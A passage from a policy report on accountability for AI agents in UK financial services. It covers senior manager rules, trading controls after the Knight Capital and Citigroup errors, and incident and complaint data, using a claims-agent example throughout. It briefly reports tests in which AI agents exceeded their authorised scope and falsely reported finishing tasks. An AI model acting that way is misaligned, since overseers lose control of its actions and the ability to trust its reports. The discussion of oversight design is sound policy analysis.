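The reasonable steps test is hard to apply when an AI agent unexpectedly exceeds its authorised scope, because a claims director can hardly be at fault for failing to prevent something that nobody in that position could have predicted. AI agents exceeded their scope in several tests disclosed in 2026, including some cited in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). These tests make it harder for a manager to call such behaviour unforeseeable, but they can't show how often it would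 occur in a claims agent with few tools and narrow permissions.

Baum and colleagues argue that firms can deal with surprises better by setting bounds beforehand, because approving each action defeats the purpose of using an agent and reviewing only the totals afterwards can come too late. Their example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason each time, so someone checking the refusals one by one would not notice that over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision.

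They propose that the person in charge write an "agenda" before the agent starts, inspect what the agent does over many cases, and revise the agenda in response. It has four parts, which the claims director might fill in as follows:

| Part of the agenda | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay valid claims promptly, but put accuracy before speed |
| Boundaries | Never close a claim only because the customer has not replied |
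| Considerations | People who have just had an accident may be slow to find documents |
| Triggers for human involvement | Pass a claim to a handler after two requests for documents, or alert a manager if abandoned claims double in a week |

The last trigger could catch the fault even if the director did not know how the agent might cause it. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because a firm can list the outcomes it wants to avoid much more easily than all the ways an agent might produce them.

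Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets the agenda owes an explanation to the people harmed, even if the agenda was sensible and nobody was at fault. Under the UK's test, misconduct depends only on fault. Senior managers must already be open with regulators, so a duty to explain harm would add most for customers, who generally cannot demand an explanation from the director personally.

The argument is philosophical, and no experiment shows that agendas reduce harm. Baum and colleagues leave out groups of agents and cases in which an institution is in charge, so their account does not directly cover an insurer. They acknowledge that an agenda and regular inspections can produce an "illusion of control" if nobody acts on the findings.

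### Are the existing rules enough?

Some argue that existing rules are enough because accountability does not depend on the technology. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports the regulators' technology-neutral approach over new AI-specific regimes. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi of PA Consulting point out that the senior manager rules have never required managers to do everything personally and already allow for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. Mills mostly agrees, despite his concerns about the observer role. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, quotes his finding that the overall framework "remains sound".

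The fault with the document requests partly supports this position. FCA rules already require insurers to handle claims fairly, so the insurer would be answerable without any new rule, whether an employee or an agent wore the customers down. But customers who give up seldom complain, so the supervisor might never hear of the problem. If it did, a director who had sampled refusals every month could plausibly argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

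Others want new technical limits and records. Han would require firms to keep the evidence behind each decision and renew an agent's authority after every material change. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a register of agents, a map of how they depend on one another, and monitors for their combined results. The FCA has moved some way towards this view. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported the regulator as saying that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Mills also wants a way to verify who authorised an agent and what it may do. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the UK does not yet define an agent's identity, and that separate industry standards may prove incompatible.

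In the claims example, a cap on claims per hour would contain a fault on the day of the hailstorm, but a limit on document requests would exist only if someone had thought of that risk. A log of every closed claim and why it was closed would let the insurer find the pattern later and reopen the files. The claims system should produce the log, not the agent, because agents in tests cited by Baum and colleagues reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

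This position is closer to the first than it sounds, because a supervisor could already treat such a log as a reasonable step without a change in the law. Writing the requirement down would have the usual advantages of a detailed rule. A good rule would require a firm to show that it can stop an agent and find the affected customers within a set time, but let the firm choose how.

The third position is that firms should not delegate some decisions at all. China's supervisor applies this to high-risk work when the AI is not explainable enough, and several US states apply it to medical refusals. Baum and colleagues think a firm should postpone high-risk uses if people cannot express their reasons to an agent, read its records or revise its bounds in time. Mills recommends a similar limit for the FCA's own work, with AI recommending or preparing actions and human supervisors keeping the key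 decisions, but he does not propose it for every firm. The difference is defensible because the FCA exercises public power and people cannot switch to another regulator, although an insurer's customer cannot switch either once a claim is under way.

A ban on automated refusals would not have stopped the agent from wearing customers down, because it never formally refused a claim. The ban would have to cover any action that closes a claim without full payment.

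### The cost of holding agents back

Suppose the insurer gives handlers the 10,000 claims that its agent now refuses each year. At 1,000 claims each, it needs ten more handlers, who cost £500,000 a year if each costs £50,000. If the agent gets 5% of these claims wrong and handlers get 3% wrong, the change prevents

$$10{,}000 \times (0.05 - 0.03) = 200 \text{ errors}$$

If a rule that reserves every refusal for humans costs an insurer £500,000 and prevents 200 errors, each prevented error costs £2,500. That is worth paying for a £20,000 theft claim but not for a £100 windscreen claim. If the agent's error rate is only 2%, the insurer pays the same £500,000 and causes 100 extra errors, so the rule harms the customers it was meant to protect. These figures leave out the risk that one fault in the agent affects thousands of claims, which justifies some caution even when the agent's average error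 rate is lower than that of humans.

Restrictions on AI also harm people who would get no service without it. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists gaps in financial advice, low rates of switching between providers and gaps in insurance cover among the problems that AI could reduce. For someone who can't afford a human adviser, a ban on AI advice may mean no advice at all. In that case, the fair comparison is between the AI's errors and the mistakes people make alone.

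Some firms may limit their agents' autonomy even if the rules don't require it. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working under supervision inside human decision processes. This forecast is based on a theoretical model and a small exploratory study, so it is weak evidence about which restrictions are worthwhile.

An insurer can measure its error rates by giving a random sample of claims to both the agent and handlers, without showing either the other's answer, and having experienced assessors settle the disagreements. The assessors should also check some of the claims on which both agreed, since both can be wrong. The sample also helps handlers maintain their judgement. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent,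 and the same is surely true of claims handlers. If handlers fully decided a random 5% of the insurer's claims, or 5,000 a year, five of them would stay in practice.

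## What did earlier accountability and trading rules achieve?

Most rules written for AI are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects, but two older kinds of rule resemble them. The UK has held named senior managers accountable for their part of a bank since 2016, and the US and the EU require firms to put automatic limits on computerised trading. The accountability rules changed how managers divide and record their responsibilities, but there is little evidence that they reduced harm to customers. Trading limits stop some bad orders, though expensive accidents have continued.

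### What managers say changed

The main official assessment is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. It also questioned its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and examined regulatory data.

Of the senior managers who replied, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% said it had improved their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

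The people who answered the PRA's questions for senior managers had two reasons to be positive. Each was in charge of implementing the regime at their firm, and each was replying to their own regulator. The PRA itself advises some caution for the second reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions involved, but the sample's size is a smaller problem than the bias, which would remain if the PRA surveyed ten times as many managers in the same way. With 120 firms chosen at random, a result of 95% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

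The evidence is strongest on organisation and paperwork. Among firms, 94% said the regime had improved handovers between managers and 79% said it had made the board's responsibilities clearer. These answers are more believable than general ones about culture because firms can support them with documents such as handover notes.

Interviews published by the University of Oxford (2024) found a similar improvement in documentation, and some interviewees thought managers were making decisions more conscientiously. Others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk because they fear personal liability. UK Finance's industry survey, *SMCR*, found that senior managers clearly understood how they could be held accountable, but some respondents complained that too much attention went to recording decisions.

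Evidence from outside the regulator is more limited. The PRA cites a yearly survey of bank employees by the industry-funded Banking Standards Board. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Part of that rise could be due to the survey covering a wider population of staff over time.

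Firms have not obviously punished more managers. They reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to these cuts. Firms must also tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In about four and a half years they sent 16 such notices about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts:

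$$\frac{7{,}850 \times 4.5}{16} \approx 2{,}200$$

That is one notice a year for every 2,200 posts. Misconduct at that level may be rare, or firms may avoid formal discipline because it triggers a report. The PRA called the number modest and planned to clarify what firms should report.

### Risk-taking and customer harm

Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had made the industry more averse to risk. UK Finance heard similar views from 60 senior managers at 25 banking institutions, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Greater caution could be good or bad for customers. One risk-averse claims director might delay an AI agent until someone has tested its refusals, while another might keep a slow, error-prone manual process because nobody gets blamed for keeping it.

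The closest academic study is from Australia. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) examined the country's first accountability regime for bank executives through a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. Executives felt more accountable, which the researchers linked to more diligent, deliberate behaviour. An earlier article, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), described the regime as working "for now". The regime had begun only in mid-2018, and executives may pay less attention once it becomes routine. The 2023 study also relied on what executives and their staff reported, not on how many customers lost money.

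A much older episode gives better evidence that personal exposure changes behaviour. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marriage laws had protected some of a couple's property from the husband's creditors, but only if they married after the change, so bankers who married later had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The date of a wedding has little to do with a banker's character, so the comparison comes fairly close to an experiment. But those bankers risked a large part of their household's wealth, whereas the PRA's fine in the TSB case, for poor oversight of an IT supplier, was about a tenth of one year's income.

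Penalties on firms have a less encouraging record. Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025) reports that US banks that faced enforcement actions and class-action lawsuits took more risk, especially if they had faced several actions. This is consistent with the view that firms treat fines as a cost of business, but it doesn't show that fines failed to deter anyone, because a reckless bank is likely both to attract penalties and to keep taking risks.

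None of this research measures harm to UK customers. The PRA's evaluation criteria covered recruitment, governance and how firms and supervisors used the regime, but not customers' losses or complaints. A simple comparison of complaints before and after 2016 would mislead, because millions of customers were then claiming compensation for payment protection insurance that banks had mis-sold years earlier. All UK banks joined the regime on the same day, so there were no similar UK banks outside it to compare them with.

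### Investigations and sanctions

Regulators have investigated few senior managers and penalised very few. In 2020 and 2024, the FCA released figures in reply to freedom of information requests. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* gives a count from between those years.

| Regulator and period | Investigations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PRA, January 2016 to late 2020 | 26 individuals | Concluded cases mostly concerned older standards |
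| FCA, March 2016 to September 2020 | 34 involving a senior manager | Not comparable with later outcome figures |
| FCA, first seven years or so | 64 under the regime | One enforcement action, with over half the cases still open |
| FCA, 2022 to autumn 2024 | 24 into senior managers opened, 32 closed | Two fines or public censures, and 28 closed with no formal action |

In the other two closed cases, the FCA stopped pursuing the suspected breach of the regime before the case ended. A senior manager whose case ran to completion between 2022 and 2024 therefore had about a 7% chance (2 in 30) of a formal sanction.

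The FCA opened 12 of the 24 cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. The law firm HSF Kramer links the fall to the regulator's decision to run fewer and faster investigations. The number has since risen somewhat. Another law firm, Ashurst, reported that 7 of 45 cases the FCA later opened into individuals concerned senior managers, including three chief executives.

Few of these cases are about controlling a complicated system. Of the 23 senior managers under investigation in 2024, the FCA listed the main issue as honesty, integrity or reputation for seven, senior manager failings for three, and systems and controls for another three. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* identifies a trend towards penalising managers who fail to tell regulators something important. The PRA did fine Iain Hunter of Wyelands Bank £119,000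 for poor record-keeping and breaches of limits on large exposures, according to Linklaters' *New SMCR fine*. But very few decisions would help a claims director judge how much checking of an AI agent is enough. After the TSB fine in 2023, Linklaters expected an "imminent series" of cases to clarify this, in *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, but they have been slow to arrive.

The regime may be working despite the low number of sanctions, because managers who take more care for fear of being investigated will commit fewer breaches. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) found that the lack of enforcement seemed to matter little, except for the signal it sends. This is plausible while the regime is fairly new, but it is harder to believe that managers will stay careful for decades if they never see a colleague penalised.

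### Why the UK is reducing the regime

The UK is now cutting the regime back, mainly to lower costs and support growth. The Treasury proposed reforms in July 2025, and it, the PRA and the FCA aim to halve the regime's burden on firms. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response to the consultation, argues that several statutory requirements add administrative work without further improving governance or conduct.

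Much of the criticism is about certification, the yearly check that firms make on less senior staff. Large firms told the government they carry out thousands of these assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority said certification makes people below the top level feel accountable. Firms know their own costs well but are less reliable judges of whether a check protects other people's money.

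The first changes took effect in April 2026. The FCA (2026) expected them to reduce the number of certification roles by around 15%, and it raised by 30% many of the size thresholds above which firms face stricter requirements. In October the regulators proposed much larger changes. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported that these would save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms would also notify the regulators of appointments to some senior posts instead of waiting for their approval.

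These larger changes depend on a bill that the House of Lords sent to the Commons in September 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The regulators are taking comments until January 2027 and hope to start in the second half of that year.

The FCA accepts that the proposals could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* quotes lawyers who make a similar point about appointments. Past figures suggest that the approval process screens out some candidates. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, so most unsuitable candidates who left the process probably did so through withdrawals, although some withdrawals will have been for unrelated reasons.

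If the projections are right, the reform pays for itself unless it causes more than about £230 million of extra harm a year. TSB put the cost of its failed IT migration at £330 million in 2018, so one additional failure of that size every 17 months would cancel the saving. Failures that large are much rarer, so the reform may well be worthwhile. The effect of small, unnoticed errors is more uncertain, and an AI system that refuses claims is likely to make errors of that kind.

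Under the new rules, senior managers would remain accountable for AI, even if their appointments no longer needed regulators' approval. Accountability would be lost one level below them, among staff in certified roles. The FCA's current list of these roles includes people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, which links the accountability regime to the other older rules that affect AI.

### Automatic limits on trading

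A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone sees them, so trading rules rely more on automatic limits than on human approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in November 2010, after some brokers had been letting customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name without any checks. Most of the rule applied from July 2011.

Under the rule, a broker's systems must check each order before it reaches the exchange. They must block any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and any that appears to be a duplicate or has an implausible price or size. The broker must keep these checks under its own control, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

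The EU's requirements, which have applied since January 2018 and which the UK kept after Brexit, cover more of an algorithm's life:

- Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset limits on the number of instruments it trades, the value of its orders and the venues it uses.
- Each order must pass limits on price, value and volume, and there is a cap on how many messages the firm sends.
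- After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on.
- Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

A firm may let a blocked order through only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. The kill function can't undo a completed trade. Similarly, an insurer that switched off its claims agent would stop further payments but wouldn't recover those already made.

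### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares when a software fault nearly destroyed it on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order of October 2013 describes how it happened:

1. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a large order into small ones and kept sending them until it had filled the large order. In 2005 engineers moved the part that counted the shares already traded, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.
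2. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required one.
3. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
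4. When trading began, the eighth server started running Power Peg. With the count of completed trades disconnected, it went on sending orders.
5. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million and within days needed outside investors to rescue it.

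Knight did have a limit that should have prevented most of this. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. The account ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short:

$$\frac{\$3.5\text{ billion} + \$3.15\text{ billion}}{\$2\text{ million}} \approx 3{,}300$$

The position was about 3,300 times the limit. Staff could watch it grow on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not raise an alarm or stop anything.

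The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first penalty under the market access rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The rule had applied for over a year when the loss occurred, and it required Knight's chief executive to certify compliance. The duty to have controls and the chief executive's certification did not ensure that anyone had connected the limit to the trading system.

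### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had working controls on 2 May 2022, but a trader was able to dismiss some of them. He meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The FCA and PRA reported in May 2024 that he typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth roughly $7,650, so he created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

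The system displayed 711 warnings in a pop-up window. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell it in pieces over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Several share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

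Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Germany's regulator fined it about €13 million. The UK regulators criticised Citigroup for lacking a hard block (a limit that no trader could dismiss) that would have rejected the whole basket. They also found that staff monitoring the market had been slow to escalate alerts.

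The blocks and the slow release of the order kept the damage to a small fraction of what the trader had typed. Less than 1% of the $189 billion that passed the blocks reached the market as completed sales:

$$\frac{\$1.4\text{ billion}}{\$189\text{ billion}} \approx 0.7\%$$

The warnings had almost no effect. Effort probably mattered, as in the experiments on human review of AI, because dismissing all 711 warnings took one click and reading them would have taken several minutes.

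### Did trading accidents become rarer?

Accidents continued. In August 2013 a fault at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to US exchanges, and the SEC later fined the bank $7 million under the market access rule. In September 2021 the EU's markets authority, ESMA, concluded that the European rules on algorithmic trading had broadly met their aims. Within eight months, the Citigroup error caused a crash, which prompted ESMA and national supervisors to begin a joint review in January 2024 of how firms use pre-trade controls.

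A list of accidents cannot show whether they became less frequent, because it leaves out the ones that controls prevented. If a firm's own system blocks an order, it never reaches an exchange, so the public has no record of it. Trading volumes and the share of trading done by algorithms also changed over the same years. Most research on the market access rule has not examined whether it reduced erroneous orders. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, for example, examined the rule's effect on liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

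Researchers know more about a related safeguard, the automatic trading pauses for individual stocks that US exchanges introduced after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, compared stocks that paused with similar ones that didn't. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. Pauses that make sense for one stock can also cause problems when hundreds happen together. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, which made it harder for traders to value some of the funds.

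The case for hard limits therefore rests more on how they work than on statistics. It is clear without a trial that a connected $2 million limit would have stopped Knight's purchases early, and that Citigroup's blocks kept $255 billion of unintended orders out of the market. The effect of the legal duty is less certain, because trading firms have strong reasons to install such limits anyway.

### What carries over to claims and credit

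Trading limits work well because software can compare an order with a current market price and a known amount of capital. An insurer can limit payments in the same way. A hard block on any payment above the sum insured would cost the insurer little, and a handler should not be able to dismiss it with one click. Refusals have no equivalent check, because there is no market price from which software could work out that a customer whose keys a burglar took from her hall should receive £20,000.

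| | Wrong trade | Wrong claim decision | Wrong credit decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software can check it against | The market price and the firm's capital | The policy limit for a payment, but little for a refusal | Later repayment of a loan, but nothing for a refusal |
| When it usually surfaces | Within minutes or hours | After a complaint or audit, if at all | After months or years for a bad loan, perhaps never for a refusal |
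| Who loses first | The trading firm | The insurer if it overpays, the customer if it refuses | The lender if it lends, the applicant if it refuses |

Knight knew within the hour that it was in serious trouble. Suppose instead that a claims agent wrongly refuses 500 valid claims a year, that one in ten of those customers complains, on average two months later, and that managers investigate after the tenth complaint. It takes 73 days for the agent to make the 100 wrong refusals that lead to ten complaints, and another 60 or so for the last complaint to arrive. By then the number of wrong refusals is about

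$$500 \times \frac{133}{365} \approx 182$$

A kill function would stop the agent instantly on day 133, but it could not have helped any of those customers. For refusals, finding the fault matters more than how quickly the agent can be stopped.

Trading firms and insurers also have different incentives. Knight lost nearly 40 times as much as it was fined, so it had good reason to connect its limit even without a rule. An insurer saves money on each wrong refusal until someone challenges it. Evidence that trading firms control their algorithms is therefore weak evidence that insurers will control refusals unprompted, and insurers need more outside pressure. Lenders are in a similar position when they wrongly turn away applicants, though they lose the profit on the loan.

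Some lessons from trading apply almost unchanged to insurance. Knight missed a server when it updated its software, which is a reason for insurers to confirm that every copy of a claims agent is running the approved version. Its attempted repair failed, which is a reason to practise restoring an old version before an emergency. The European rule that disables a trading strategy after a set number of runs could also help. For example, an insurer could make its agent stop after every 200 refusals until a handler had read a sample of them and switched it back on.

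The evidence on personal accountability is strongest for handovers and clear responsibilities, and it should carry over best there, because an AI system needs an owner just as a department does. It carries over less well to an AI system's errors. Fear of sanctions can prompt managers to act only if they can find out that something is wrong, and the regime's record so far comes mostly from cases where the failure was obvious to everyone or managers concealed what they knew. Recruitment could also become difficult. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made senior posts hard to fill, but a few had trouble finding a head of operations because the job is so broad. That post is likely to cover an AI agent's technology.

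## What do incident data on AI decisions in finance show?

Public data show that some AI decisions in finance have led to serious disputes involving many people. Nobody can use these data to calculate how often AI decisions are wrong or harm people, or to determine whether AI does better than the people it replaced. Firms report technology failures to supervisors, customers complain, and researchers collect news stories, but few of these records identify decisions that an AI system made, and none counts all the decisions it made.

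### Technology failures in the EU

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms must report major technology incidents to their national supervisors. The European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets counted 3,383 such incidents in the first year (*2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents*, 2026). This is 0.18 per firm, which implies that the Act covers roughly 19,000 firms.

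A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report that gives the cause about a month later. The public sees only anonymous totals from these reports.

Firms choose the cause from five categories: malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events. If the motor insurer's AI claims agent crashed during a hailstorm, the insurer would probably report a system failure, and readers of the totals could not distinguish it from a payment server failure.

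A wrong decision might never be counted as an incident. The Act defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. An agent that misreads a policy exclusion while running normally arguably doesn't compromise security. Even if the insurer treated the misreading as an incident, 500 wrongly refused customers would be far below the threshold for clients affected, which is more than 10% of the service's users or more than 100,000 people. The refusals could count towards other criteria, such as repeated complaints from different customers.

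The total also depends on how firms report. If a shared supplier fails, every bank it serves may report the failure separately, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. The European Supervisory Authorities give this as one reason banks accounted for more than 60% of the incidents. They warn that the number of incidents does not by itself indicate risk.

Most of the incidents seem to have been fairly mild. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. The cost figures are much less reliable, because about 40% of reports gave no costs, another 15% left the field blank, and some firms entered a date instead of the amount of money they had recovered. The reports are reasonable evidence that European firms contain most of their technology failures, but they provide almost no evidence about wrong decisions by systems that were working.

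### Reports to UK regulators

UK firms already have a general duty to tell the FCA about serious problems. The FCA's *Information on third-party and cloud service incidents* (2026) reports that firms had notified it of 5,313 operational incidents since the start of 2021. Of these, 1,421 came from failures at third parties, and 64 of those involved cloud providers. The requester also asked how many of the 64 concerned AI services. The FCA replied that it does not record this and would have to review the files by hand. The law did not require it to do so, but 64 files are few enough for a supervisor to review if it wanted the answer.

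From 18 March 2027, the FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) will require firms to report an incident that risks causing consumers intolerable harm from which they can't easily recover, or that threatens the soundness of firms or the stability of markets. The FCA expects the report within 24 hours of the firm deciding that the incident is serious enough to report. Banks and large insurers will have to complete a form with 43 fields, listed in the legal text (FCA, 2026). None of the fields is specifically about AI, though a firm could mention AI in the written description.

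The form lists two types of incident, disruption of a service and loss of data, where "loss" includes damage to the data's accuracy. The FCA's insurance example is a failed upgrade that cuts off access to a claims platform. If an AI agent stays online but refuses 2,000 valid claims, the incident doesn't fit either type well. The insurer would still have to tell the FCA, because firms must disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, but it might do so in an email to its supervisor that isn't counted in the incident statistics.

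The FCA's incident form also leaves out near misses. If a claims handler notices after ten refused claims that the AI agent is misreading an exclusion and switches it off, the insurer has probably prevented a lot of harm, and other insurers that use the same model would benefit from knowing about the error. The FCA had a practical reason to leave such cases out, since firms were already worried about having to report too many minor incidents.

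The same reform requires larger firms to file a register of their important suppliers. Under the FCA's rules, firms must give the type of service and a brief description for each supplier. If those entries identify AI services, the register could give the regulator a first rough measure of exposure, though it would count contracts rather than decisions. A supplier whose agent decides 80,000 claims a year might appear as a single entry, just like one whose tool summarises meetings.

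### An international format

The UK form draws on the Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), a voluntary template of 87 items, 39 of them optional. The template is meant to let firms describe an incident in the same terms to several authorities. It sets no reporting triggers or deadlines, and the Board collects no reports, so there is no count of FIRE reports to examine.

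FIRE's lists of incident types and causes have no entry for AI. If two insurers received the same faulty update to the model behind their claims agents, one might report poor testing as the cause and the other a failure at the supplier. Both answers would be defensible, and an analyst comparing the reports might not realise that they describe the same fault.

FIRE also includes a field for how the firm discovered the incident, with options including customers, staff and monitoring tools. The UK will require its larger firms to report this. If supervisors could identify the reports that involve AI, this field would be among the most informative, because an insurer that keeps learning about its AI agent's faults from customers is not monitoring it well.

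### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require official AI-specific incident reports, but this requirement does not yet apply in finance. It covers developers of high-risk systems, which in finance are those that assess people's creditworthiness or set life and health insurance prices. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the delay is now law. The rules will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European trade body. The first full year of reports is therefore likely to be 2028.

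A developer will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "serious" narrowly. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and large-scale, as when a credit-scoring system excludes people whose names come from a certain region. The Commission also gives a wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm from AI, but a single refusal would not meet the large-scale test.

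This filter is sensible, since no authority could investigate every mistaken refusal, but it means someone has to notice a pattern before anyone reports it. The applicant sees only their own refusal, and the developer may not see any. The lender is best placed to notice a pattern if it compares approval rates between groups.

The draft also covers overlaps with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert. Developers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. A failure in a bank's own credit-scoring system might therefore appear in one set of figures, both or neither. Motor claims are not a high-risk use, so the claims agent's wrong refusals would not appear in the AI Act figures.

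### Public databases

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on the press. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project launched in 2020, and its editors group reports of the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find cases in news coverage. The OECD counts an event as an incident if AI led to harm and as a hazard if it could have. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new cases across all industries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

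Neither collection has a reliable count of wrong decisions by financial firms' own AI systems. Users can filter the OECD's monitor by industry, but the "finance" category also includes cases in which criminals clone a voice to trick a bank's customer. AI contributes to the harm in those cases, but the bank has not delegated a decision to it.

An entry in an incident database is evidence only that someone publicly alleged harm. The AI Incident Database includes 2019 complaints that Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. In 2021 New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. Entries also vary enormously in how many decisions they cover. The Cigna dispute concerns more than 300,000 alleged claim denials, and an editor could reasonably record it as one incident.

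Duplicate reports, by contrast, can inflate the count. If 50 outlets cover a lawsuit, the ruling and the appeal, software has to link all the stories to the same denials to avoid counting them more than once. A wrongly refused £300 windscreen claim, meanwhile, will almost never make the news.

### Complaints

UK customers who can't settle a dispute with a firm can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. In its response to the Mills review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) said it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, although around three-quarters of UK firms were using it. It did not say how many complaints it had received.

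This is weak reassurance, because customers often don't know what caused the outcome they are complaining about. The woman whose car was stolen would tell the ombudsman that her insurer had wrongly refused her claim, but she wouldn't mention AI unless the refusal letter did. The ombudsman has asked the FCA to make firms explain how AI contributed to an outcome, which would also make these cases much easier to count.

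Complaint totals can change a lot for procedural reasons. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports that the ombudsman received 400 motor finance complaints in the last three months of 2025, down from 14,400 a year earlier. The FCA had paused the handling of these complaints, so the drop does not show that car buyers had become happier with their loans.

Complaints about insurers' AI may increase partly because customers use AI to write them. The ombudsman estimates from a small early sample that AI contributed to as many as 35% of the responses to its initial assessments. If chatbots make it easier to write a complaint, the ombudsman will receive more complaints about both wrong and correct refusals.

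The ombudsman found for the customer in 34% of the complaints it resolved in one quarter, according to *FOS* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. The figure leaves out everyone who gave up earlier or never complained, so it doesn't measure how often firms make errors.

### Denials and appeals in American health insurance

American health insurers provide the best figures, because many must report how many requests they denied as well as how many denials patients appealed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for mainly older people. In 2023 these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered, at least in part:

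$$3{,}200{,}000 \times 0.117 \times 0.817 \approx 306{,}000$$

If every unappealed denial was correct, at most about 306,000 denials were wrong, or 9.6% of the total. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total number of wrong denials would be about 2.6 million. The appeal figures alone don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, and the reversal rate alleged against UnitedHealth has the same limitation.

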